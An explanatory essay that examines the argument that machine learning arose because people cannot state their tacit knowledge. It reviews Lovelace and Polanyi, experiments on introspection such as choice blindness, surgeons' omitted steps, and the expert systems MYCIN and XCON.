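# Programming machines from people's explanations of their own thinking, and why machine learning uses training instead

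## What is the argument about introspection and programming?

Programmers can make a computer do a task either by writing out the instructions themselves or by letting the computer adjust a program automatically until it does well on examples. The second method is called machine learning, and it now produces most of what people mean by artificial intelligence. One old explanation for its rise is that people do many things without being able to say how, and a programmer cannot write down what nobody can say. People who give this explanation often add that a system built from examples should be no better at explaining itself than people are.

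Anyone who remembers long division from school can explain the steps. To divide 952 by 7, you work out how many sevens go into 9 (one, with 2 left over), bring down the 5 to make 25 (three sevens, 4 left over), bring down the 2 to make 42 (six sevens, nothing left over), and read off 136. A programmer can turn these steps into a program, a list of instructions that a computer follows exactly, and the program will then divide numbers nobody has tried before. An instruction like this, written by a person, is called a hand-written rule.

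Almost everybody finds recognising a friend in a crowd easier than long division, but almost nobody can explain how they do it. In a talk, the computer scientist Peter Norvig used himself as a typical example. He recognises his friends and family but can't write down how, yet he knows how to train a computer to do it by showing it examples.

A face recogniser of that kind starts as a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The computer runs the formula on a photograph, compares the resulting name with the right one, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with a great many photographs. This process is called training, and a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training is called a learned system. The textbook chapter *What is deep learning?* describes machine learning as discovering rules from examples of the expected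 result. No person wrote those rules, and they exist only as parameter settings.

Knowledge is explicit if a person can put it into words, rules or formulas that someone else could follow, as with long division. Tacit knowledge, such as knowing a friend's face, shows in what a person does, but the person cannot fully put it into words. If people had introspective transparency, meaning they could report the steps of their own thinking accurately and completely, all their knowledge would be explicit or could quickly become so.

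### Lovelace's condition and Polanyi's dictum

Ada Lovelace stated the half of the argument about machines in 1843, about a century before electronic computers existed. She had translated Luigi Menabrea's 1842 French account of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added long notes of her own. In one of her notes in Menabrea and Lovelace, she denied that the Engine could originate anything and then gave the condition for what it could do: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

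She meant knowing the operations, not the answer. In an earlier note she worked out that eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations takes 330 rounds of the same three operations (two multiplications and a subtraction), and that three reused punched cards could direct them all without anyone having solved the equations beforehand. Her condition also doesn't specify where the knowledge comes from, so it can be met by a method from a mathematics book or by one that someone noticed in their own head.

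The part of the argument about people comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his opening example, face recognition. A person can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. The police can give a witness drawings of noses, mouths and hairlines to combine into a likeness, but the witness can use them only because he can already match each drawing to the face he remembers, and he cannot put into words how he does that.

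*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) offers a reason why people cannot put some of what they know into words. When people recognise a face or ride a bicycle, they rely on many clues and small movements while attending to the person or the road. They could notice some of these clues if they tried, but others, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, they cannot experience at all. Switching attention to the parts tends to spoil the performance, and a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can come to a halt. In Polanyi's view, a pupil therefore has to discover by his own effort what the teacher could not tell him.

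The economist David Autor wrote in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) that before a computer can do a task, "a programmer must first fully understand the sequence of steps" it requires. People crack eggs, identify birds from a glimpse and write persuasive paragraphs without knowing the steps, so engineers could not program those tasks. Autor named this constraint Polanyi's paradox, and added that computer scientists now try to get around it with machines that learn from human examples.

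### The argument in five steps

The reasoning that people draw from these sources goes roughly as follows.

1. If people could completely state how they do a task, programmers could write a program for it.
2. For many tasks, nobody managed to write the program.
3. So people cannot completely state how they do those tasks.
4. So machines must learn those tasks.
5. So nobody should expect a learned system to state its rules.

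Step 1 applies Lovelace's condition to self-knowledge, and John von Neumann later defended a stronger version of that condition. Step 2 is a historical claim. The argument's problems are in the three inferences it introduces with "so".

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2 by the rule "if A then B, not B, therefore not A", because step 1 is about what programmers *could* write and step 2 is only about what they *did not* write. The argument also needs the no-other-obstacle premise, that nothing else blocked the programmers, which is easy to doubt. The computers of the time may have been too slow or had too little memory. The full statement may have been too long for any team to type in and check. Specialists may have been able to say much more than anyone asked them. Or the description may have suited a brain and not a computer. In *Introspection in AI*, the machine-learning researcher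 Roger Grosse (2013) counts this last possibility among the plausible objections to building programs from introspection at all, since a computer performs billions of operations a second in sequence, while a brain has better associative memory. Any of these obstacles would make step 2 true even if people knew how they think.

Autor's version avoids the difficulty because it argues in the opposite direction. He assumes that the skill is tacit and concludes that programmers will fail, whereas the five-step argument starts from their failure and concludes that the skill is tacit. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they rely on different claims. Step 1 depends on a complete statement being sufficient for writing a program, while Autor's argument depends on explicit understanding being necessary. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, and a failed programming project is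 evidence about introspection only if the claim in step 1 is true.

Even if step 3 holds, the five steps support, at most, the claim that people cannot now state their method by looking inward. They do not show that nobody could ever write it down. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, allowed that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that someone might find out how cyclists keep their balance. His point was that people could cycle before anyone had found this out. Autor also allows for such discoveries when he writes of processes that engineers "or the scientific community at large" do not understand. Philosophers and management theorists disagree about how far these discoveries can go. According to the survey by Chuma and colleagues, Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi hold that people can turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge through metaphor, analogy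 and models, while Haridimos Tsoukas holds that they can only display it. Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into kinds that differ in how far they can be made explicit.

Step 4 assumes that a hand-written program has to do the task the way people do it, which might be called the copying premise. Daniel Susskind, another economist, found this premise in Autor's argument. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018), he objects that machines could follow rules that people don't. If he is right, programmers can invent a different method when people can't explain their own. For example, Grosse describes a mathematics program that the mathematician Tim Gowers and the linguist Mohan Ganesalingam built partly by watching themselves solve routine problems. He notes that standard theorem provers, which do not work that way, were far more powerful.

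The word "must" in step 4 is also too strong as a historical claim. Alan Turing proposed a learning machine in 1950 partly to save programmers' labour. In *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell says the field spent fifty years writing intelligent programs by hand, then discovered that training them was much easier and more successful. Ease is a reason to train a system whether or not anyone could have written it. Researchers also train systems on tasks whose rules everybody has. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, complains in Communications of the ACM about a project that trained a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, even though the puzzle's rules are simple and available.

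The missing premise in step 5 is that whatever stops people from stating their rules also stops the learned system from stating its rules, or stops anyone else from doing so on its behalf. Autor's wording suggests this premise, since he describes learning machines as "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply", and a system that uses our rules might be expected to be as unable to state them as we are. Susskind denies that the rules are ours. He cites a system that learned to classify skin cancers from 129,450 past cases, and AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo won the second game after placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move that experts had traditionally condemned. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from three days of play against itself, with no human examples from which it could have inherited rules.

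Susskind still expects learned systems to be hard to understand, but for the opposite reason: their rules are *unlike* ours. Kambhampati's reason is closer to Susskind's than to Autor's. He sees little reason to believe that people will be able to interpret the reasoning of systems that learn their own representations from raw data. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and argues that the systems are valuable because they resist being reduced to rules. None of these positions follows from step 3. A person's inability to report a rule reflects the limits of introspection, whereas a researcher can read, copy and alter every parameter of a learned system, which nobody can do with a brain. Experiments are needed to determine whether that access yields an explanation.

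### Four meanings of "transparent"

The argument depends on what it would take to "completely state" how one does something. The phrase implies four requirements, and a person's explanation might meet some of them but not all.

A report has to be *accurate*, meaning that its steps must be the ones the person actually took. Polanyi's cyclist may ride perfectly well with "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how he stays upright. Scientists may be no better at describing their own thinking. Grosse mentions Jeff Shrager, a cognitive scientist who spent three years training as a molecular biologist and found no examples of the cross-domain analogies that his colleagues had called fundamental to discovery. Researchers test this requirement in experiments on how much of their own thinking people can report.

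A report also has to be complete, and an accurate one can leave things out. Polanyi's favourite evidence was an experiment by Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they could not identify which ones. Polanyi concluded more broadly that every explicit statement relies on someone's tacit grasp of how to understand and apply it, so "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". This is too broad to support the five-step argument, because it also applies to long division, which programmers had no trouble with. Programming must therefore require only that the rules cover the cases the program will meet. The record of expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules which specialists usually supplied in interviews,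 tests whether such rules do.

Explanations can also lack *detail*. "Tall, with a thin face and grey eyes" may be true and may include every feature the speaker noticed. But Polanyi observed that such a description usually fits millions of other people, even though the speaker could tell the man from all of them at a glance. The British police of his day built composite pictures from a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, but used them only as one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough: the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking. In a judgement such as a diagnosis or a forecast, the missing detail is often how much weight each factor gets. Researchers can measure the loss by comparing the rules people state with rules a computer learns from the same people's decisions.

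Last, the report has to be *executable*, meaning that a machine can carry it out. Polanyi noticed that instructions work on a pupil because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill the gap between the words and the act, and that to that extent the teacher has not defined what the pupil must do. A conventional program cannot fill that gap. The instruction "Look for the family resemblance" helps a person, but it doesn't specify any steps that a programmer could code.

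The mismatch can run in the other direction too. A cyclist who starts to tip by an angle *a* while moving at speed *v* should steer towards that side along a curve whose radius *r* obeys

*r* ∝ *v*² / *a*

so that doubling the speed calls for a curve four times as wide. Polanyi offered the formula as an example of knowledge that is useless to a learner, who cannot keep his balance by taking it to heart. An engineer could put it straight into the controller of a self-balancing bicycle. Here the explicit rule came from physics, and no cyclist had to find it by introspection. Asking whether a complete description of a person's thinking would be enough to write the program isolates this last requirement, because the question grants accuracy, completeness and detail from the start.

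## How much of their own thinking can people report?

Researchers can test people's accounts of their thinking by influencing a decision in a measurable way and then asking the person to explain it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, did this by inviting passers-by in a shop to take part in what looked like a consumer survey. Fifty-two people examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, picked the pair they thought was the best quality, and gave their reasons.

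People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if the question made no sense.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a decision usually don't recall how they made it, but report what seems a plausible cause. Someone may say they preferred a stocking for its weave, even if its position on the table influenced them, because the weave seems a more likely reason. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. Polanyi had written that people know more than they can tell. Nisbett and Wilson added that people also sometimes report things about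 their own thinking that they can't know.

On this view, an explanation can be correct without introspection if the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. Participants read a long file about a woman who wanted to work as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen a file, guessed the effects.

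The readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects on their ratings of her intelligence (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. The readers' reports were much less accurate for how much they liked her (−0.31), how sympathetic they thought she was (0.14) and how flexible they thought she was (0.11), and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

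Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice because they didn't want to look silly. The researchers also hadn't interrupted people in the middle of a decision or coached them in observing themselves, so the experiments could not show that accurate reports were impossible.

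### Reasons for choices people did not make

The stocking experiment also can't show which shoppers were wrong, because the effect of position appears only in the totals. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Each of 120 participants judged 15 pairs, and for three of those pairs the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and handed over the one the participant had rejected.

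Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% when their later interviews are counted. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some explanations fit only the wrong photograph, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. A few fit only the original, such as a remark about a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found that they matched the ordinary ones in emotion, detail and certainty. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

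Some of these people may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments, with a total of 64 people, in which a computer made the swaps and a camera recorded the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first, 41 people judged colour photographs and reported about 56% of the swaps. After the researchers revealed the trick, the same people correctly identified 84% of the swaps, including more than four-fifths of those they had not reported. Ten participants had never reported a swap, and nine of them explained that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten had still given reasons for a choice they had not made.

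The evidence from the second experiment, which used black-and-white faces closer to those in the original experiment, is weaker. The 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported at the time. But they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had reported, so forgetting probably explains part of the low figure. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened at swaps they didn't report, but this doesn't show whether they consciously knew what was wrong.

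Other evidence suggests that people do miss the swaps. Johansson told The Psychologist that interviews with the original participants had confirmed that they weren't simply afraid to say something odd was going on. Vogel's Lund University thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, finds that the effect persists even when experimenters tell people to look for swaps. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports that people speak up more often when the experimenter seems unreliable, which could mean that they are less polite to such an experimenter or that they check the experimenter's work more carefully.

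People therefore probably know what they chose more than 13% of the time. The explanations matter more for the argument about programming, because a listener could not tell the reasons given for a real choice from those given for a false one, whether the speakers were fooled or playing along. A programmer who interviews a specialist has the same problem with the specialist's explanations.

Coaching, which Nisbett and Wilson had not tried, seems to help people report their thinking. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students. For one of each student's three swapped pairs, the interviewer laid the photograph face down and spent between 17 and 45 minutes taking the student back through the choice. The interviewer asked questions such as what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how the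 student knew they had decided, but never asked why. After these interviews the students detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without an interview.

The guided accounts were also far longer, averaging 2,900 words against 208, and described actions as well as reasons. One student said he compared the faces by laying the first over the second in his mind like a tracing, but nobody could check whether he had. Spotting a wrong photograph shows that people remember the one they chose, but not that they know how they chose it, and spending half an hour recalling a face is good practice for remembering it. The experiment was also small, with about two dozen guided trials, and the interviewer knew which cards were false.

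### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) offered a theory of which reports to trust. They argued that at any moment a person is attending to a small amount of information in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud during a task says this information as it passes, first putting it into words if it is an image, which changes the thinking very little. But if an experimenter asks for motives, or for anything the person would not normally attend to, the person has to answer by making an inference about their own thinking.

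People doing long division can report some of their thinking but not all of it. Someone dividing 952 by 7 aloud will say "one, two left over, bring down the five", because they need those numbers for the next step. They won't say how they know that three sevens are twenty-one, because the answer comes to them without any steps they could report.

Delay makes people's reports worse. After many trials they remember little about any single one, and if asked a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?", they may put together a theory from whatever they can recall. Practice also makes reports worse, because a frequently repeated process becomes automatic and leaves fewer intermediate results in memory. Ericsson and Simon also attributed the inaccurate reports that Nisbett and Wilson had collected to missing memories, arguing that the researchers had asked for information their participants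 never attended to. If the shoppers gave no thought to the position of the stockings, they had no memory of its influence to report.

This explanation could become circular if psychologists decided that a person hadn't attended to something only after she had reported it wrongly. To avoid this, Ericsson and Simon analysed the task first and predicted what a person must be holding in mind. They also asked for specifics. A person who merely agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals gives weak evidence, since she could say so without remembering anything. If she names the goals, and they fit the other evidence about how she solved the problem, she probably remembers them. Researchers have built programs from think-aloud records of this kind.

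### How well people know what they weighed

Most everyday decisions involve several considerations, and testing one planted influence, such as position, reveals little about whether people know how they weigh the others. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured this knowledge directly in five studies with 1,144 people. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table of nine attributes. Two of the three used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

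At the start, the researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute and reported which of three common shortcuts they had used.

To check the reports, the researchers needed an independent estimate of what each person had done. The textbook model of such a choice gives each option a value

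*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

where each *x* is how the option scores on an attribute and each *w* is how much the person cares about that attribute. Suppose that size has a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality has 0.20 and nothing else counts. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715, and one that scores 0.4 and 0.9 is worth 0.48, so this person takes the bigger home. A computer can run the calculation backwards and find the weights that best reproduce somebody's 100 choices. The researchers did this for every participant, for the textbook model and for versions with the shortcuts, and then compared the fitted weights with the reported ones.

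The two sets of weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the home studies and 0.57 in the film study. About half the people in the home studies had an easier task because they had used a single attribute and only needed to name it. Excluding people who used a single attribute lowered the averages to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. The researchers also asked a separate group of 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and nobody guessed higher than 0.80.

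People knew less about which of three shortcuts they had used: deciding on one attribute alone, counting every relevant attribute equally, or noticing which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. Morris and colleagues report that 35% and 36% of participants in the home studies and 47% in the film study correctly identified the whole combination of shortcuts they had and hadn't used. Guessing would have produced about 17%. On this question, the decision scientists had predicted the home result almost exactly.

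The remaining two studies used a harder version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Each observer saw all the choices of one earlier participant and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights and method. The people who had made the choices did better, even without a bonus. Their reported weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. They were also 24–35% more likely to name the right method. A theory that everyone shares about why people choose homes can't explain that advantage. A private theory about oneself might, such as "I'm the kind of person who hates a small flat", and the researchers could not rule this out. But if people were relying on such theories, one would expect those with more experience of choosing homes or films to be more accurate, and they were not.

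Morris and colleagues argue that studies of this kind in the 1970s and 1980s made people look ignorant of their own thinking partly because researchers assumed that everybody used the textbook model. Only 40% of the new participants did. If a person considers which home is bigger, but not by how much, the model fits their choices badly, and the estimated weights can be wrong even when the person's report is right. The older studies also relied mostly on small groups of undergraduates and choices without consequences. The objection about the model does not apply to the stocking experiment, which needed no model because the stockings did not differ in quality.

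The two results are compatible. All nine attributes were on the screen and were sensible things to care about, whereas position was not on anyone's list and was not a sensible reason. Nobody has shown that participants in the newer studies would have noticed the influence of something odd, such as which column a home appeared in. Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether people can report the influence of subtle visual cues.

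For the argument about programming, the most important limit is that the experimenters supplied the attributes. A participant read that one kitchen was better than another and never had to look at a kitchen and see that it was shabby. The film-goers got scores for plot and dialogue that other viewers had already worked out. The studies therefore test whether people know how they weigh things they have already perceived and named, and leave out whether people can say how they perceive them. Even the shortcuts came as ready-made descriptions. (Researchers have since given language models a similar weight-reporting test.)

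### What surgeons leave out

Experts have more to report than people choosing a film, and years of practice may have made more of their thinking automatic. Surgical teachers have measured what surgeons leave out by comparing their descriptions of an operation with a full list of its steps. The usual way to compile such a list is cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews in which the interviewer presses for every action, every decision and the conditions for each alternative.

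*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The full list had 46 items. On average, the experts left out 71% of the background clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

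The 70% often quoted as the share of a procedure that experts omit is closer to the share of decisions they omit. The cricothyrotomy lessons omitted about 60% of the items overall. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found that surgeons who described an emergency artery repair without help omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. They also found that a structured interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the unaided descriptions, a separate figure that is easy to confuse with the first. Both figures are based on only four surgeons in the unaided group and one in the structured interview.

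Surgeons can describe some of the steps they leave out. When interviewers prompted the three cricothyrotomy experts, the share of items they described rose from 44% to 66%. They still left out a third, but each item was on the list because some surgeon had described it. The list can't include anything that every surgeon does and none can describe, so these figures don't measure how much knowledge of that kind there is.

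Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, tested whether the recovered steps were useful. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to ordinary teaching or to teaching based on the interviews. On a 19-point test with an artificial model, the group taught from the interviews scored 17.75 and the other group scored 15.14. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, since the researchers based its checklist on the same interviews. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test.

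Campbell and colleagues say that experts leave things out because they no longer have conscious access to practised knowledge. That is too strong for steps that experts can recall when asked a few good questions. It fits better with the details that remain unsaid within a step. For example, one item on their checklist tells the trainee to confirm the right place on the throat "by touch", but doesn't say what the fingers should feel. A human trainee can still learn from this instruction by touching the throat.

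### Where reporting stops

By 1977, psychologists agreed that people have almost no access to the workings of perception and memory. Nisbett and Wilson thought it absurd to ask someone how much they had relied on converging lines when judging a distance. People asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name can usually say only that it came to them. Later work has given no reason to revise this, but it does correct Nisbett and Wilson on deliberate choice. People can report the considerations they attend to, the intermediate results they hold in mind and, at least when the attributes are laid out in front of them, roughly how much each attribute counts. They are less reliable about how they combine these into a decision. People often leave practised steps out of an unprompted account, but questioning recovers some of them.

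The third step of the argument about programming, that people cannot completely state how they do certain tasks, is therefore true of many tasks, but people can usually report some parts of a task and not others. They can explain almost all of how they do long division and almost none of how they recognise a friend. Choosing a home is between the two. A renter could give a programmer fairly accurate weights for size, traffic and kitchen quality, and the program would choose much as the renter does, but somebody would still have to look at the kitchen and score it.

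## What happened when programmers encoded what experts said?

From the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs meant to solve problems the way people do. They gave people logic problems and number puzzles, recorded them thinking aloud, and compared the recordings with the steps their programs took. One puzzle is a sum with letters in place of digits:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver is told that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to match the other nine letters to the other nine digits. Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving* (1971), estimate that testing five a minute would take a month, yet many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes.

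People do this by working on the column with the fewest unknowns. The right-hand column is D + D = T, and D is 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. Further left, O + E = O, which can happen only if E is 0, or if E is 9 and a 1 carries in. T is already 0, so E is 9. Simon and Newell found that everyone who solved the puzzle filled in the letters in roughly the same order, and a program that uses this method has to follow that order too.

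They reported that selective search of this kind accounted for most of the behaviour they had observed in letter sums, logic proofs, and chess. They described the match in words and did not score it. But their first program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems by processes that differed from people's in important ways. A later program kept its outline plan for a proof separate from the detailed expressions, while people moved freely between the two.

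Critics complained that all three tasks were highly structured, and that the theory applied only once a person had found a way to represent the problem. Simon and Newell admitted that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers about how people find one. Someone also had to work out from each recording what the solver knew at each moment. Waterman and Newell were trying to automate this work in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (1971).

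The chess work also showed that a human method may not be the best one to program. Players explore one line of moves, return to the starting position and try another, because they can't remember many positions at once. A chess program called MATER kept a list of positions and always continued from the most promising one. Simon and Newell judged this more efficient than the players' method.

### MYCIN

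By 1970, Simon and Newell were interested in programs made of separate if-then rules, because a programmer could add a rule without rewriting the others. Expert systems used the same format for professional work. A programmer interviewed a specialist, wrote down what the specialist said as rules, ran the program on test cases, and took the mistakes back to the specialist. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes such programs as depending mostly on knowledge experts have put into words and rarely reasoning from first principles.

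MYCIN, a program from Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended drugs for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the cause. One of its best-known rules goes roughly like this:

*If the organism is Gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.*

Gram-negative bacteria don't hold a particular dye. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a specialist's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, where 1 means certain. If a doctor was 0.8 sure the organism was rod-shaped, the rule contributed 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

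Suppose that the doctor is sure of all three facts, and that another rule, based on where the infection started, supports Bacteroides with a factor of 0.5. MYCIN combined two supporting factors *a* and *b* as

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

which gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The new evidence removes half of the remaining doubt. The order makes no difference, and the total can never exceed 1. But if the two clues nearly always occur together, the formula counts much of the same evidence twice.

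MYCIN's designers devised the formula for combining the rules and their weights, so the specialists had to supply only the rules and weights. People are less reliable at reporting how they combine rules than at reporting the rules and weights themselves. MYCIN could also display the rules behind its advice to justify it, which may be why some people assume that any explainable program must be an expert system.

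In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. They collected ten treatment plans for each case: MYCIN's, the one the patient had received, and one each from five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the plans without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

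The judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's plans, an average of 55.5% of the Stanford specialists' plans, and 30% of the student's. The drugs MYCIN recommended would also have worked against the infection in all ten cases, as would the drugs recommended by three of the five specialists.

MYCIN received 52 favourable judgements out of 80, and the top-rated specialist received 50. With only ten cases, this was good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. The judges often disagreed with one another, which lowered all the scores.

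The specialists' explanations were also not the only reason MYCIN did well. Yu and colleagues say that the rules also drew on published cases and hundreds of hospital records. And MYCIN worked from written summaries, so a doctor had already examined the patient and noticed signs such as a purple rash, and the specialists never had to explain how to see one.

Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use. The evaluation had left open its cost, its legal implications and whether doctors would accept it.

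### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, used an expert system in its business. Its customers chose their own combinations of parts, so nearly every order was different. Employees called technical editors had to check that each order was complete and work out where each part went. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a program for this job, and in December 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His program was called R1 at the university and XCON at Digital.

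McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981) that he spent a few days learning the job from an engineer who had already divided it into smaller tasks, and took home two manuals. Three months of work produced about 250 rules, enough to handle simple orders. Under a typical rule, if the program was placing a certain kind of module and a suitable rack had enough free slots, it next checked for panel space.

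McDermott then ran XCON on harder orders and showed the results to Digital's experts. When they found a mistake, they explained it and told him what the program should have done. These conversations usually reminded the experts of related situations, so one mistake could lead to several new rules. McDermott had guessed that the first version contained half the knowledge it needed. Five months later, XCON had about 750 rules, three times as many as the first version, and most of the new ones dealt with special situations.

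The experts at Digital had sworn to McDermott that they had told him everything relevant to two of the tasks, "falsely, it turned out", though they had not been hiding anything. He concluded that experts could supply some of their knowledge only after seeing the program make a mistake for lack of it. The surgeons who left out steps until an interviewer pressed them had the same difficulty.

In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and 10 of them involved a finer level of detail than the technical editors normally worked out. Digital began using the program in January 1980. According to a Middlesex University teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year.

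XCON showed that Digital's editors could explain enough of their job for someone to write a program from what they said, provided that somebody kept showing them mistakes and the program was easy to extend. Digital's earlier failures therefore didn't mean that the editors couldn't say how they did their job. McDermott blamed those failures on conventional programming tools, which he thought unsuited to a task that needed so much knowledge.

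The problem reports from XCON's first year of use give a rare breakdown of what goes wrong in an expert system. Between May and December 1980, plant staff filed reports on about 40% of orders. About two-fifths of these reports were due to XCON's rules, split roughly evenly between wrong rules and missing ones. The rest were divided about equally among wrong descriptions of parts, mistakes in typing the order, and cases in which XCON had been right and the person reporting the problem was confused.

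The rules added in the same period support the same conclusion. McDermott's team had rewritten the program more compactly, with about 500 rules, and by December it had about 850. Roughly 100 of the new rules supplied knowledge that the reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave the program abilities that Digital had not originally asked for or that McDermott had postponed, such as planning where cabinets should stand in a customer's room.

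XCON kept growing. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), counts 2,500 rules and says that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the program, and the company later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1987 there were 6,200 rules, and about half changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). XCON still performed well enough, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language.

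Most of this burden came from changes to the products. Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge in the program changed each year. An engineer who had designed a new disk drive could presumably explain where the drive plugged in, but somebody still had to write the rule and check it against thousands of others.

### The bottleneck and common sense

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field, thought the main obstacle was getting knowledge out of experts and into rules. This became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The phrase covers several separate difficulties. An expert may be too busy for months of interviews, may forget to mention something, may be unable to put what they know into words, or may be able to explain it in English but not in the form a program needs.

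A later project shows how hard that last step can be. Russ (2003) reports in *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF* that when specialists entered knowledge into a system themselves, they each produced only about five to seven inference rules during the evaluation. He proposed having the computer derive rules from examples, which are easier for people to describe. Researchers had done this with soybean diseases more than twenty years earlier.

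Expert systems were also brittle, which means they could fail badly on cases just outside their rules. Before McDermott's team added rules about rooms, XCON did not account for walls, which a new technical editor would know about without being told. It laid out all the cabinets in one straight line, however long, so it could not work out the length of some cables.

Douglas Lenat, another computer scientist, thought programs were brittle because they lacked this kind of common knowledge, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write it down. Lenat (1995) gives examples. You have to be awake to eat. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such things out because every reader already knows them. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it could learn the rest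 by reading.

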